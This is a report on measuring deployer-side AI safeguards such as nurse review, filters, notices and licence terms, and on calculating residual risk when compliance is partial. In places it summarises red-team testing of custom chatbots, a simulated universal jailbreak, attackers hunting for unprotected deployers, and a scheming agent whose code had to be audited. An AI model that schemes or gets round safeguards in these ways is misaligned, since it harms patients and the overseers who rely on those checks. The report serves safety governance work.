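The *compliance rate* for a safeguard is the share of deployers, or of their traffic, for which the safeguard is actually in place. The figure of 85 per cent for clinics where a nurse reads replies was hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured a real compliance rate. Researchers have measured related things, such as how often custom chatbots break OpenAI's rules and how many New York employers post a notice about their hiring software. Before using such a number, a reviewer should ask whether the method could have detected the safeguard.

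### What each method can detect

| Method | Notice that users are talking to AI | Filters and subject limits | Review by a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers' own statements | A claim only | A claim only | A claim only |
| Test conversations by people posing as customers | Yes | Partly, for the questions they try | Sometimes its absence, never its presence |
| Automated scans of public apps | Yes, if the software recognises the wording | Partly, but across thousands of apps | No |
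| Traffic seen by the developer | Only if the model gives the notice itself | Instructions to the model, but not filters on the deployer's computers | Almost never |
| Documents or logs supplied on request | Yes | Yes, if the logs cover what the filter did | Yes, but not how carefully the reviewer read |
| Incident reports | Only after someone complains | Only after someone notices harm | Only after someone notices harm |

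A notice is the easiest safeguard to check from outside, because a tester only has to open the clinic's website. Checking the notice owed to a rejected tenant takes more work, since the tester would have to apply for the flat.

A tester can also ask a chatbot for something its filter should block. If the chatbot refuses, the tester can't tell whether the deployer's filter, the developer's classifier or the model itself was responsible, so a deployer could remove its filter and still pass. Goh and colleagues, who recommend testing a whole application from outside, ran 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder versions against two chatbots before their public release. They warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk. An application with a poor score may still be safe, for example if a login page keeps attackers away.

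Human review is very hard to detect from outside the clinic. A tester posing as a patient can tell that review is missing if the chatbot gives medical advice immediately, but a ten-minute delay doesn't show that anyone reviewed the reply, because the software may just be slow. Fake patients also take up nurses' time, so a developer should use them sparingly.

When a conversation continues, the developer's traffic may contain two weak signs of whether a nurse reviewed its replies. The clinic's software often sends the earlier messages back with each new one. If a patient's follow-up question reaches the developer 15 seconds after a 250-word reply, nobody spent a minute reading that reply first. And if a nurse edited the reply, it may come back in her wording. A developer that saw no edited replies in thousands of conversations would have reason to ask the clinic about its nurse. Nobody seems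 to have tested either sign, and the developer can't compare wording if it keeps no copies of its replies.

The best evidence of human review is therefore in the clinic's own records, provided the clinic doesn't choose which ones to show. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI sales agents, used a sensible selection method. Auditors read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations from each of two agents, spread across websites and months, and every conversation that an automated monitor or a visitor's complaint had flagged. A random sample supports an estimate of how common a failure is. Flagged conversations help find rare failures, but including them in the estimate would make failures look more common than they are.

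Deployers' statements can be wrong even when nobody is lying. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* checked whether the privacy policies of some chatbot apps disclosed all the data the apps could share. Only 15 per cent did, and some of the apps' creators had misunderstood their responsibilities.

### Custom GPTs and OpenAI's policies

OpenAI lets people build their own chatbots, called custom GPTs, by writing instructions for its models and uploading documents. They can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store after a partly automated review. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether published GPTs followed OpenAI's policies.

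They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", collected 821 GPTs and managed to test 782. A model wrote five direct requests for each GPT, inviting it to break a policy on romance, privacy or academic cheating. The same model then judged the answers, and its judgements closely matched a person's on a set of 40. Of the 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7 per cent) broke a policy at least once, including 98.0 per cent of the romantic GPTs, about two-thirds of the academic ones and 7.4 per cent of the cybersecurity ones.

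The overall figure depends on which search words were used, so it isn't the share of all custom GPTs that break the rules. Searching for "girlfriend", for example, finds the GPTs most likely to break a ban on romantic companions. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that their rates are a lower bound, because longer or more devious conversations might expose further violations. This is reasonable for the GPTs they tested, but not for the rest of the store.

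Their standard is also strict, since a GPT fails if any of its five answers is bad. A GPT that complies with a fifth of such requests would fail about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). That standard suits a test of whether a chatbot *can* break a rule, but a safety argument usually depends on how often it does.

People who repeat the result can easily leave out that it comes from a sample. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, applies the 58.7 per cent to custom ChatGPT assistants in general. Another study of the same store, *GPTracker*, collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months and identified 2,051 misused ones, or about 0.3 per cent. This isn't the true rate either, because the study recorded only 28,464 conversations, too few to cover most of the GPTs.

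Rodriguez and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models without customisation, and this comparison is more useful for a safety argument. GPT-4 alone received the same verdict as the custom version on 93 per cent of the 688 sets of requests compared, so most violations came from the underlying model. GPT-4 alone broke a policy on 362 sets, and the custom version complied on only 14 of those, about 4 per cent. Those 14 are the study's closest evidence of a deployer's safeguard working, and some may be due to chance. In 34 other cases, the custom version broke a policy when GPT-4 alone did not. Many builders of romantic GPTs presumably wanted the behaviour that the policy forbids, so the result may not apply to clinics.

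The test cost $10.06 in model fees, or just over a cent per GPT, so a developer could afford to repeat it every week. OpenAI's response took longer than the test. Five days after the researchers sent their evidence, OpenAI asked them to report each GPT on a public form, which they considered unfeasible. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs were no longer available.

### New York employers and the missing denominator

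Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Compliance should be easy to check, because much of the evidence has to be public.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They covered 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up largely of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

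The roughly 95 per cent of employers with missing documents weren't necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no notice might use no such software, or might email its notice to applicants, which the students wouldn't have seen because they never applied. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which a missing document doesn't show that anyone broke the rule.

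The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used software covered by the law. The 14 reports would mean that 70 per cent of covered employers had published an audit if 20 used such software, but only 7 per cent if 200 did.

A developer measuring how many clinics have a nurse review their chatbot's answers has to leave out clinics that don't need one, such as those whose chatbots only book appointments. The developer of a hosted model can use its traffic to find the clinics whose chatbots give medication advice, then ask those clinics for their review records. It needs both the traffic and the records to calculate what share of the clinics that need the safeguard apply it.

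### When the inspectors miss the problem

A later official audit suggests that even the right documents help little if the reviewer is careless. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems.

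A developer relying on the city's review would have estimated a failure rate of about 3 per cent, compared with 53 per cent from the state's. The state's auditors blamed poor procedure, because the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The law's rules may be partly responsible too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify what evidence a bias auditor should collect or how to interpret it, so two competent people could reach different verdicts.

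The state's auditors also called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring software, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. The study reported no known complaints to the department at the time of the students' research. This may not mean that employers were complying, because many complaints might never have arrived. Developers who count complaints about their deployers should first submit a few test complaints and check where they end up.

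### Licence terms lost in reuse

The developer of an open-weight model has no traffic to search and often no list of customers. It may put its conditions in the model's licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had a licence from a family that restricts what people may use a model for. It concluded that new tools are needed to track whether users obey such restrictions.

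Researchers can track whether a model's licence terms carry over when someone builds on it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) took models with more than 20 likes and looked for them in software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They checked that each project's code loaded a model, then scanned its licence files, which gave them 136,375 cases. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application, permissive terms had replaced restrictive ones. Licences written for AI models, with limits on use, carried over in only 0.4 per cent of cases.

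These figures don't show that 99.6 per cent of the projects use the model for something forbidden. A recipe app can drop a clause against military use without breaching it. But the next person to copy the app's code may never learn that the clause exists. If a developer's licence required a nurse to read the model's medical advice, that condition could be lost in the same way before the model reached a clinic.

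Careless copying may explain some of the loss, because projects also drop terms that restrict very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 paper by the same researchers, examines licences such as MIT and Apache, which allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. When a model came with a proper notice, only 5.75 per cent of applications kept it. Yet 74.2 per cent of the applications had complete licence documents of their own, so their programmers evidently knew how to document a licence.

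*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift from restrictive to permissive licences when people modified one model to make another. The paper suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. These studies all cover public models or code, so they can't show how a hospital that downloads a model for private use treats the licence terms.

### Checking notices in 2026

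The EU's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, but there seems to be no broad audit yet of whether chatbots give such notice. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes one company's check of its own chatbot. The team found an AI icon, an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes, and a product name that alluded to a well-known chatbot. They judged these sufficient and recorded their reasons. The work took about two hours in all.

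A company checking itself has an interest in passing, but outsiders could do a wider audit with little work. At ten minutes per chatbot, a tester could check 60 in ten hours. The tester would need a list of chatbots to choose from, and no public register exists. The developer of a hosted model has a list of its direct customers, but it may not know which websites they run or who buys through a reseller.

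### Why enforcement totals are not a rate

Developers publish some figures on rule-breaking. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, along with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 bans overturned on appeal.

The bans cannot be turned into a rate because Anthropic does not report how many accounts it had or how many of them it checked. The total also mixes different kinds of account and offence. Anthropic can ban people for breaking its consumer terms or for using Claude from an unsupported country, offences unrelated to a clinic's safeguards. The total also leaves out customers who only received a warning.

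The number of bans can rise while violations fall. Suppose 1,000 deployers break a rule this year and the developer catches and bans 100 of them. If 500 break it next year but better monitoring catches 200, the number of bans doubles even though half as many deployers broke the rule. Appeals also don't show how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. It overturned about 3 per cent of the bans that people appealed, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been banned by mistake.

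Monitoring rarely reveals that a nurse is missing, so a clinic could go without one for the whole six months and add nothing to the 1.45 million.

Anthropic's report contains no compliance rate for any deployer-side safeguard, and no other developer seems to publish one. Some may have such figures internally.

### How many deployers to check

A developer can estimate the share of deployers that apply a safeguard without checking every one. It can check a random sample from the list of deployers that need the safeguard, with each equally likely to be chosen.

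Suppose it checks 30 and finds the safeguard in all of them. It still can't conclude that every deployer has the safeguard. If a share *p* of a large number of deployers lack it, the chance that 30 random picks include none of them is

(1 − *p*)³⁰

If 9.5 per cent of deployers lacked the safeguard, a sample of 30 would still contain no failures about 5 per cent of the time (0.905³⁰). A developer that finds no failures in such a sample can therefore claim, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that no more than about 9.5 per cent of deployers fail.

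To get that limit below 5 per cent, the developer must check 59 deployers and find no failures, because 0.95⁵⁸ is just over 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁹ is just under it. Getting below 1 per cent takes 299. If one of the 59 lacks the safeguard, the limit rises to about 7.8 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent with one failure takes 93 deployers. The developer should settle the number in advance, because if it keeps adding deployers until the result looks good, it will eventually get a good result by chance.

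The calculation also assumes that the check always detects a missing safeguard. If test conversations expose only half of the clinics without a nurse, 30 clean results are consistent with up to about 19 per cent of clinics failing, twice the earlier figure. For human review, 30 sets of records would be much stronger evidence than 30 test conversations.

### Counting deployers or counting traffic

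Deployers differ greatly in size, so the share that comply can be very different from the share of patients they protect. Suppose 100 clinics send 10,000 replies about medicines in a month. Ten large clinics send 800 each, and 90 small ones split the remaining 2,000 equally.

| Who lacks a nurse | Clinics failing | Replies nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the small clinics | 45% | 10% |
| Two of the large clinics | 2% | 16% |

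A developer that counted clinics would worry far more about the first row, though more patients get unreviewed advice in the second. For harm to ordinary patients, the share of replies is usually a better measure than the number of clinics.

The developer can estimate it by picking replies at random from its traffic, instead of picking clinics. It might choose 59 replies about medicines and ask each clinic for the record of that reply, with the reviewer's name, the time of the decision and the text the patient received. Large clinics will come up more often, as they should. The method can also catch a clinic that has a nurse on weekdays and nobody at night, which a weekday morning visit would miss. Since the developer chooses the replies, the clinic can't offer its tidiest records, though it could still forge them.

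If all 59 replies had a reviewer, the developer could claim that fewer than 5 per cent of replies about medicines go out unreviewed. The claim would cover only replies that the developer's search recognises as medical. The sample would also provide very little evidence about small clinics, which would supply about 12 of the 59 replies. If the developer suspects that small clinics review a smaller share of their replies, it should sample them separately.

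Neither measure helps much against people who mean harm because, as with the companies selling chatbots to biologists, an attacker will look for the one deployer that doesn't check its customers. A random sample will probably miss that deployer.

### Why volunteers mislead

It is much easier to ask all deployers for their records and count the replies, but those who answer tend to be the ones applying the safeguard. Suppose 700 of 1,000 clinics have the required nurse reader. If 80 per cent of those answer, and only 10 per cent of the others do, the developer hears from 560 clinics with a nurse reader and 30 without. It would calculate a compliance rate of about 95 per cent when the true rate is 70 per cent.

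Something similar may have happened with the bias audits in New York. These audits report *impact ratios*, which divide the rate at which the software selects people from one group by the rate for the most favoured group. In American employment law, a ratio under 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. *Null Compliance* examined 386 ratios in published audits and found only nine below 0.8. Yet people who work in the audit industry told researchers that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fall below that line. Some of these people also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

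A developer can limit the damage from missing answers by reporting the lowest and highest compliance rates they allow. In the clinic example, 410 clinics never answered. If none of them has a nurse, the compliance rate is 56 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 97 per cent. That range is too wide to be of much use, but reporting only the 95 per cent rate among clinics that answered would hide the uncertainty. The developer could narrow the range by choosing 59 of the 410 silent clinics at random and following up persistently with each one. Any clinic that still refuses to answer should count as having no nurse.

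## Deciding how much a safeguard may count for, and revising the argument when it is missing

A developer that has estimated how many deployers apply a safeguard, and how much harm it prevents where they do, can work out how much *credit* the safeguard deserves. Credit is the reduction in risk that the safety argument attributes to the safeguard. The risk that remains is the *residual risk*:

residual risk = baseline × (1 − compliance × effectiveness)

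The baseline is the harm that would occur if no deployer had the safeguard. Compliance is a share between 0 and 1. Effectiveness is too, except that it can fall below 0 if a safeguard adds more mistakes than it removes, as review by the Los Angeles caseworkers might have done.

### A worked example

Suppose that without any review, a model's medication advice would harm a patient in 4 of every 10,000 conversations, and that a nurse who reads the advice prevents 80 per cent of this harm. An untested nurse probably prevents much less. If the developer gives review full credit, it assumes that a nurse reads the advice at every clinic, and the residual risk is 4 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.8 per 10,000 conversations.

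If 90 per cent of clinics have a nurse, the residual risk is 4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 1.12, which is 40 per cent higher than if every clinic had one.

This calculation treats all clinics as the same size. If the clinics without a nurse are large and handle 40 per cent of the conversations, nurses cover only 60 per cent, and 2.08 remains.

Those clinics may also have patients who are easier to harm, perhaps because they take several drugs at once. If their baseline is double that of the other clinics, an average of 4 means a baseline of about 2.86 at clinics with a nurse and 5.71 at those without. Review cuts the 2.86 to 0.57 but leaves the 5.71 unchanged, so the overall average falls to about 2.63.

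Suppose the developer had decided beforehand to accept no more than 2 harmed patients per 10,000 conversations.

| What the developer assumes | Harm per 10,000 conversations | Reduction | Within the limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clinic has a nurse reading | 0.8 | 80% | Yes |
| 90% of clinics do | 1.12 | 72% | Yes |
| 90% do, but the others handle 40% of conversations | 2.08 | 48% | No |
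| The others' baseline is also double | 2.63 | 34% | No |

In the last three rows, a survey of clinics would report the same compliance rate of 90 per cent. To calculate the residual risk properly, the developer has to work out the harm at each deployer and add the results:

residual risk = Σ *wᵢbᵢ*(1 − *cᵢeᵢ*)

For each deployer *i*, *w* is its share of all conversations, *b* its baseline, *c* the share of its conversations that the safeguard covers, and *e* the safeguard's effectiveness in those conversations. The simple formula gives the same answer if compliance is defined as the share of baseline *harm* that arises where the safeguard is in place. In the last row that share is 43 per cent, although 90 per cent of clinics comply.

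A developer won't know the baseline of every clinic. It could sort clinics into a few groups, such as hospitals and small practices, put typical questions from each group to the model, and have pharmacists count the dangerous answers. For any group it can't assess, it should assume the highest baseline that seems plausible.

The formula also shows where more effort would help. In the last row, even if the nurses never missed anything, the figure would fall only to 2.29, because some clinics have no nurse. To get down to 2 at the nurses' current level of performance, the developer needs nurses in clinics that account for at least 62.5 per cent of the baseline harm. Persuading one large hospital group to assign a nurse could therefore help more than years of better training for the existing nurses.

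The average also hides a tenfold difference in risk between patients at clinics without a nurse (5.71) and patients at clinics with one (0.57). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle by which risk managers sometimes accept a higher risk in one place if they have achieved at least as large a reduction elsewhere. A developer that reports only the average is applying something like this principle without telling the patients who bear the higher risk. It should also report the figure for each group.

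### When the same deployers skip everything

Suppose the developer also requires a filter that halves whatever harm is left after review, and 90 per cent of clinics have one. Multiplying the effects of the two safeguards assumes that clinics that skip review are as likely as the others to have the filter. On that assumption, review at 90 per cent compliance leaves 28 per cent of the baseline harm, and the filter leaves 55 per cent of that, or 15.4 per cent of the baseline.

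That calculation assumes that a clinic without a nurse is as likely as any other to have the filter, but a clinic that never read the usage policy will probably have neither. If the same tenth of clinics skip both, the clinics with both safeguards contribute 9 per cent of the baseline (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5) and the clinics with neither contribute 10 per cent, for a total of 19 per cent.

Adding more safeguards makes the error worse. With a third safeguard that prevents 90 per cent of the remaining harm, again at 90 per cent compliance, multiplying gives 2.9 per cent. If the same clinics skip all three, the true figure is 10.9 per cent. Further safeguards that those clinics also skip could not bring it below 10 per cent, because a tenth of the harm arises in those clinics.

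At least 15 per cent of the harm remains with review and the filter together, and it is exactly 15 per cent if no clinic skips both. A developer that surveyed nurse review and filter use separately can therefore conclude only that between 15 and 19 per cent remains. Asking each clinic in the sample about both would have let it count the clinics with neither.

The 19 per cent figure also depends on the filter halving the harm that nurses miss. If the filter misses the same mistakes the nurses do, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 28 per cent.

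### Mistakes in the baseline

A developer can count a safeguard twice without noticing. Suppose it takes its baseline from injuries reported by clinics, most of which already have a nurse reviewing the model's answers. The reported rate is 1.12 per 10,000, which the developer multiplies by 0.28 to allow for review, getting 0.31. But the reported rate already reflects the harm the nurses prevented, so the right answer is still 1.12. The baseline has to come from tests of the model's unreviewed answers, or from clinics known to have no reviewer.

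Relying on deployers can also change the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 4 because the developer trained the model to refer most medication questions to a pharmacist. Since nurses now read the answers, the developer removes this caution so that patients get fuller replies, and the baseline rises to 10. With full credit for review, the residual risk seems to be 2, half the old baseline. But if nurses cover only 60 per cent of the harm, the residual risk is 5.2, which is higher than the 4 from the cautious model without any nurse review.

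Giving a deployer's safeguard too much credit is probably most dangerous when the developer relaxes one of its own safeguards in return, because clinics that ignore the requirement then lose the protection they had. The developer should be especially strict about the evidence in that case.

### How much to claim

A developer can give a safeguard no credit, give it the lowest credit consistent with measurements, or claim safety only for deployers that have the safeguard.

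Giving a safeguard no credit is right when either its compliance rate or its effectiveness is unmeasured, because their product is then unknown. It is also right when the deployer might be the attacker. In the example, the developer would then have to show that 4 harmed patients per 10,000 is acceptable, which it isn't under the developer's own limit, or hold back medication advice. But if most clinics do have good nurses, their patients lose useful advice because the developer didn't do a survey. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) warns that risk estimates that are too cautious may end up "crying wolf" and burden AI companies unnecessarily. The warning is about tests of the developer's own safeguards, but a developer that always assumes the worst about deployers has the same problem.

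If the developer has measured both factors, it can use the low end of each estimate. Suppose it sampled 59 replies and found that a nurse had reviewed every one, which supports a claim of 95 per cent coverage. In a separate test, nurses caught 45 of 50 planted errors, which supports a catch rate of about 78 per cent. The credit is 0.95 × 0.78, or 74 per cent, which leaves a rate of 1.04 per 10,000. If the developer had taken both results at face value, it would have claimed 0.4. Each low figure has perhaps a one in 20 chance of being too high, so the chance that both hold is at least 90 per cent. The nurses who took the test also need to resemble the ones reading the sampled replies. If only well-run clinics volunteered for the test, the 78 per cent doesn't apply to the others.

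Measurements only show what deployers have done so far, so the developer needs a margin in case some stop using the safeguard. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin that allows for people bypassing or deactivating safeguards, but developers' own frameworks often leave such margins out. One way to set the margin is to recalculate as if the most important deployer had dropped the safeguard. If a hospital group that accounts for 20 per cent of the baseline harm reassigned its nurses, the 1.04 would rise to 1.66, which is still within the limit of 2. If it had risen above 2, the argument would have depended on one customer's staffing decisions. Safety analysts in the chemical industry often use a simpler rule, which credits an operator who follows a procedure with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

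The third choice is to claim safety only for clinics with a nurse, where the residual risk in the example is 0.57. This is honest only if the developer turns the other clinics away or has a separate argument for them, because their residual risk is 5.71. The developer should state how many deployers and how much traffic the claim excludes.

A conditional claim also needs an end date. Barrett and colleagues limited RobotCorp's safety claim to three months and to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could still propose code, but nobody could add it to the product until the tests had been repeated. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for some improvement in the system's abilities after release. Once the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. For the clinics, the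 claim could lapse when a quarterly report is late or the developer replaces the model.

A developer can combine these choices. For example, it could make a conditional claim for a hospital group whose records it has inspected, use measured figures for the clinics it sampled, and give no credit for safeguards at customers it knows only by account number.

### What medical-device makers may count

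Medical device manufacturers have had to decide for decades how much to rely on instructions to users. Most follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard that covers software used as a medical device (ISO, 2019), so it could apply directly to some clinic chatbots.

Under the standard, a manufacturer must consider ways to control a risk in a fixed order. It first tries to make the design itself safe, then adds protective measures, and relies on safety information for users last. For an infusion pump, this might mean a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose, then a device that stops the pump if it runs too fast, then a line in the manual telling the nurse to check the rate. Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasons for the same ranking in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives general guidance to people who write safety standards. Measures built into the product are likely to keep working, but guards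 can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow the information.

A usage policy should rank last among safeguards because it is information that a clinic may not follow. Software that holds every medication reply until a nurse releases it is closer to a protective measure. But it can't make the nurse read carefully, so the developer would need to test how carefully she reads before giving the software much weight.

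The 2012 European edition was stricter about credit. Its annexes, printed in the British version, BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), pointed out "content deviations", where the standard departed from EU law. One concerned information for users. EU law required manufacturers to tell users about the risks that remained after all other measures. The annex concluded that telling them didn't reduce those risks further, and that manufacturers shouldn't count any reduction from it.

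This seems too sweeping, because some instructions do prevent accidents. A draft paper by the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2015), which represents organizations that check devices before sale in the EU, distinguishes two kinds of information. "Information for safety" tells people what to do or avoid so that a dangerous situation doesn't arise, as in "Call our pharmacist before you change your dose." "Disclosure of residual risks" tells them what danger is left, as in "This assistant may make mistakes about medicines." A developer could reasonably claim some credit for the line about the pharmacist if a trial showed that patients call, but it should claim none for the warning about mistakes.

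The 2012 deviations referred to an older EU directive, which the Medical Device Regulation has since replaced. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* describes the Regulation as aligned with the standard's principles, and traces much of the earlier disagreement to an annex that the 2019 revision removed. The flat ban on credit may therefore no longer apply in that form. But the Regulation also puts safety information last. According to NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, a consultancy's guide, the main remaining difference is how far manufacturers must reduce risk. The international standard lets them stop when further reduction is no longer reasonably practicable, while European law requires them to reduce risks "as far as possible".

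Taken literally, that phrase would require manufacturers to keep reducing risks indefinitely. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017) warned that a strict reading could keep safe and affordable devices from patients. The Regulation, in the copy published as Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, requires manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

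AI developers could use that test when they consider leaving a hazard to deployers. If a developer could prevent the harm itself without much hindering legitimate users, a rule for clinics is a poor substitute, even if clinics follow it well. If the developer's own filter would also stop a hospital pharmacist from getting doses she needs, the developer has a reason to rely on the nurse, and should then measure what the nurse catches.

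### Credit against attackers

The calculations above suit accidents. But attackers will look for a deployer without the safeguard, as in the example of the biology chatbots, so 99 per cent compliance doesn't cut the risk from attackers by 99 per cent.

Clymer and colleagues measure such safeguards by how long they delay an attacker. In their example, a hypothetical developer pays skilled testers to get harmful answers past its safeguards and records how long each answer takes. It then estimates how this delay would affect a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Suppose the novice would need 20 days of work with an unrestricted model to reach a given chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30. He would then need 50 days to reach the same chance. Some attackers would give up before then, and the developer credits the safeguards with stopping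 them.

The same approach can be used for deployers' safeguards. An attacker who applies to the 100 biology companies in random order, spending an hour on each, will find the one that doesn't check its customers after about 50 hours on average. The companies' checks therefore delay him by roughly a week of work, or not at all once somebody posts that company's name online. A developer could claim that week of delay if it had evidence for it. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

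### When a safeguard turns out to be missing

Suppose the developer learns that a large hospital group took its nurses off the review queue in the spring. This is a defeater, like those the RobotCorp team listed. The developer could deal with it as follows.

1. Work out which claim it breaks. A claim that every clinic has a nurse fails as soon as one doesn't. A claim that nurses cover at least 62.5 per cent of the baseline harm may survive, if the hospital group isn't too large. A claim limited to clinics with a nurse still holds, but no longer covers the hospital group.
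2. Look for the same failure elsewhere. If the group's software supplier made the review queue optional in an update, its other customers may have switched it off too. The developer should also check whether any other part of the argument relies on those nurses, for example to notice messages about self-harm.
3. Recalculate the residual risk with no credit for the group, however good the manager's explanation.
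4. Choose a response, from those compared below.
5. Find out what happened in the meantime. The group has the replies that went out unread, and a pharmacist could go through those about the riskiest drugs and phone the patients.
6. Restore the credit only when new records show that the nurses are back. A letter promising that they will be is only a plan.

The choice of response depends on how much harm would remain under each one. The table continues the worked example, in which 2.63 patients are harmed per 10,000 conversations, most of them at clinics without a nurse.

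| Response | Harm per 10,000 conversations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the safety claim and change nothing else | 2.63 | Patients are no safer |
| Move the safeguard upstream, with a developer's filter that halves the harm at clinics without a nurse | 1.49 | The filter also blocks some sound advice |
| Narrow access by switching off medication advice at those clinics | 0.34 | Their patients have to ask somebody else |
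| Stop supplying those clinics | 0.34 | They lose appointment booking as well |

The last two figures leave out any harm to patients after they ask elsewhere. If they turn to a general chatbot without access to their medical records, the true figure could be much higher.

Withdrawing the claim makes the developer honest, but it does not protect the patient who asks about her tablets tomorrow. It is enough on its own only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the developer has to combine it with one of the other responses.

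Switching off medication advice seems the best first step in most cases. The developer of a hosted model can do it within hours and reverse it as quickly, and it gives the hospital group a strong reason to bring its nurses back. It works only if the developer can recognise medication advice in the traffic, and some will get through. A filter or further training takes longer to prepare, but it protects patients at clinics with undiscovered lapses. If one inspection finds five clinics in the same position, the problem is probably general, and the developer would do better to provide the safeguard itself than to deal with each clinic in turn. Ending supply makes sense when a deployer has forged its records, because the developer can't trust its other reports.

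Ziosi and colleagues describe similar expectations for the most advanced models. Developers should reassess the risk after each new measure and, if it is still unacceptable, add more measures, halt deployment or recall the model. But the developer earns money from the hospital group and has to decide, under pressure from its sales staff, whether to cut off part of the service. It would do better to write down the trigger and the response before the first customer signs up. A rule such as "If nurses cover less than 62.5 per cent of the baseline harm, we switch off medication advice wherever we have no current report" is hard to reinterpret afterwards.

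### How quickly the developer has to act

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on how quickly the developer responds. The developer promises to correct the deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise towards its limit, either by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access. It keeps testing the safeguards after release and always estimates the risk a month ahead, so the argument holds only if a month's warning is enough.

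To check this, they simulated a sudden failure in which somebody publishes a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because a novice needs a long time to turn answers into a weapon, so a one-month response was quick enough in that simulation. They stress that one month is an arbitrary placeholder and would be too slow for harms that an attacker could cause in days.

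Wrong medication advice is one of the fast harms because it can injure someone on the day the nurse leaves. The developer's month to fix a lapse also starts only when it finds out. Suppose the hospital group has 100,000 conversations a month. At the original example's rate of 4 per 10,000, losing its nurses means about 32 more injured patients each month. If clinics report every three months, a report will reveal a lapse about six weeks after it starts, on average. With another month to fix it, about 80 more patients will have been injured. If the developer checked records monthly and switched off medication advice within a day of finding a gap, the figure would be about 17.

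The example case also assumes that the safeguards will stay in place, because nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That is reasonable for a filter on the developer's own servers but false for a nurse acting as a safeguard, whom a hospital manager can reassign. A developer that adapts this case to deployer-side safeguards has to replace that claim with evidence that deployers are complying, and keep the evidence up to date.

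Estimating a month ahead also works well here. If nurses now cover 70 per cent of the baseline harm, and coverage shrinks by 2 per cent of its current level each month, it will drop below 62.5 per cent after about five and a half months. If a correction takes a month, the developer has to start after four and a half, while coverage is still above that level. Clymer and colleagues also suggest practising the response before release. A drill might reveal that nobody on duty at the weekend has permission to restrict a customer's access.

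### Open-weight models

The example safety case covers only models that customers reach through the developer's own service. With an open-weight model, the developer can't switch off medication advice at a clinic or stop supplying the clinic, so two of the four responses in the table are unavailable.

Moving the safeguard upstream now means publishing a corrected version and hoping that people install it. If 5 per cent of the clinics still using the old version replace it each month, 54 per cent of the original group will still be using the old version after a year (0.95¹²).

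The developer can still withdraw its claim by changing the model's documentation. But a clinic that bought the model inside another firm's product may never see the change, and copies on other websites may keep the old text. The developer could also take the model down from its own page, which would slow new downloads but wouldn't affect anyone who already has the model.

Barrett and colleagues met the same problem with RobotCorp's products. Suspending a scheming agent stops it from writing more code, but doesn't remove its code from robots that customers have already bought. They proposed auditing every released version that contained the agent's work. If a version failed, the firm would recall the robots through its existing product-safety process, which works only because RobotCorp knows who bought them.

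An open-weight developer therefore has to decide before release how much credit to give a safeguard, and it must be able to defend that amount even if compliance later falls and nobody can correct it. It can give no credit for protection against misuse. For accidents, it might claim that the model is safe in clinics with a tested reviewer, but it can't keep the model out of clinics without one, so it needs a separate argument that the model is acceptable there without review.

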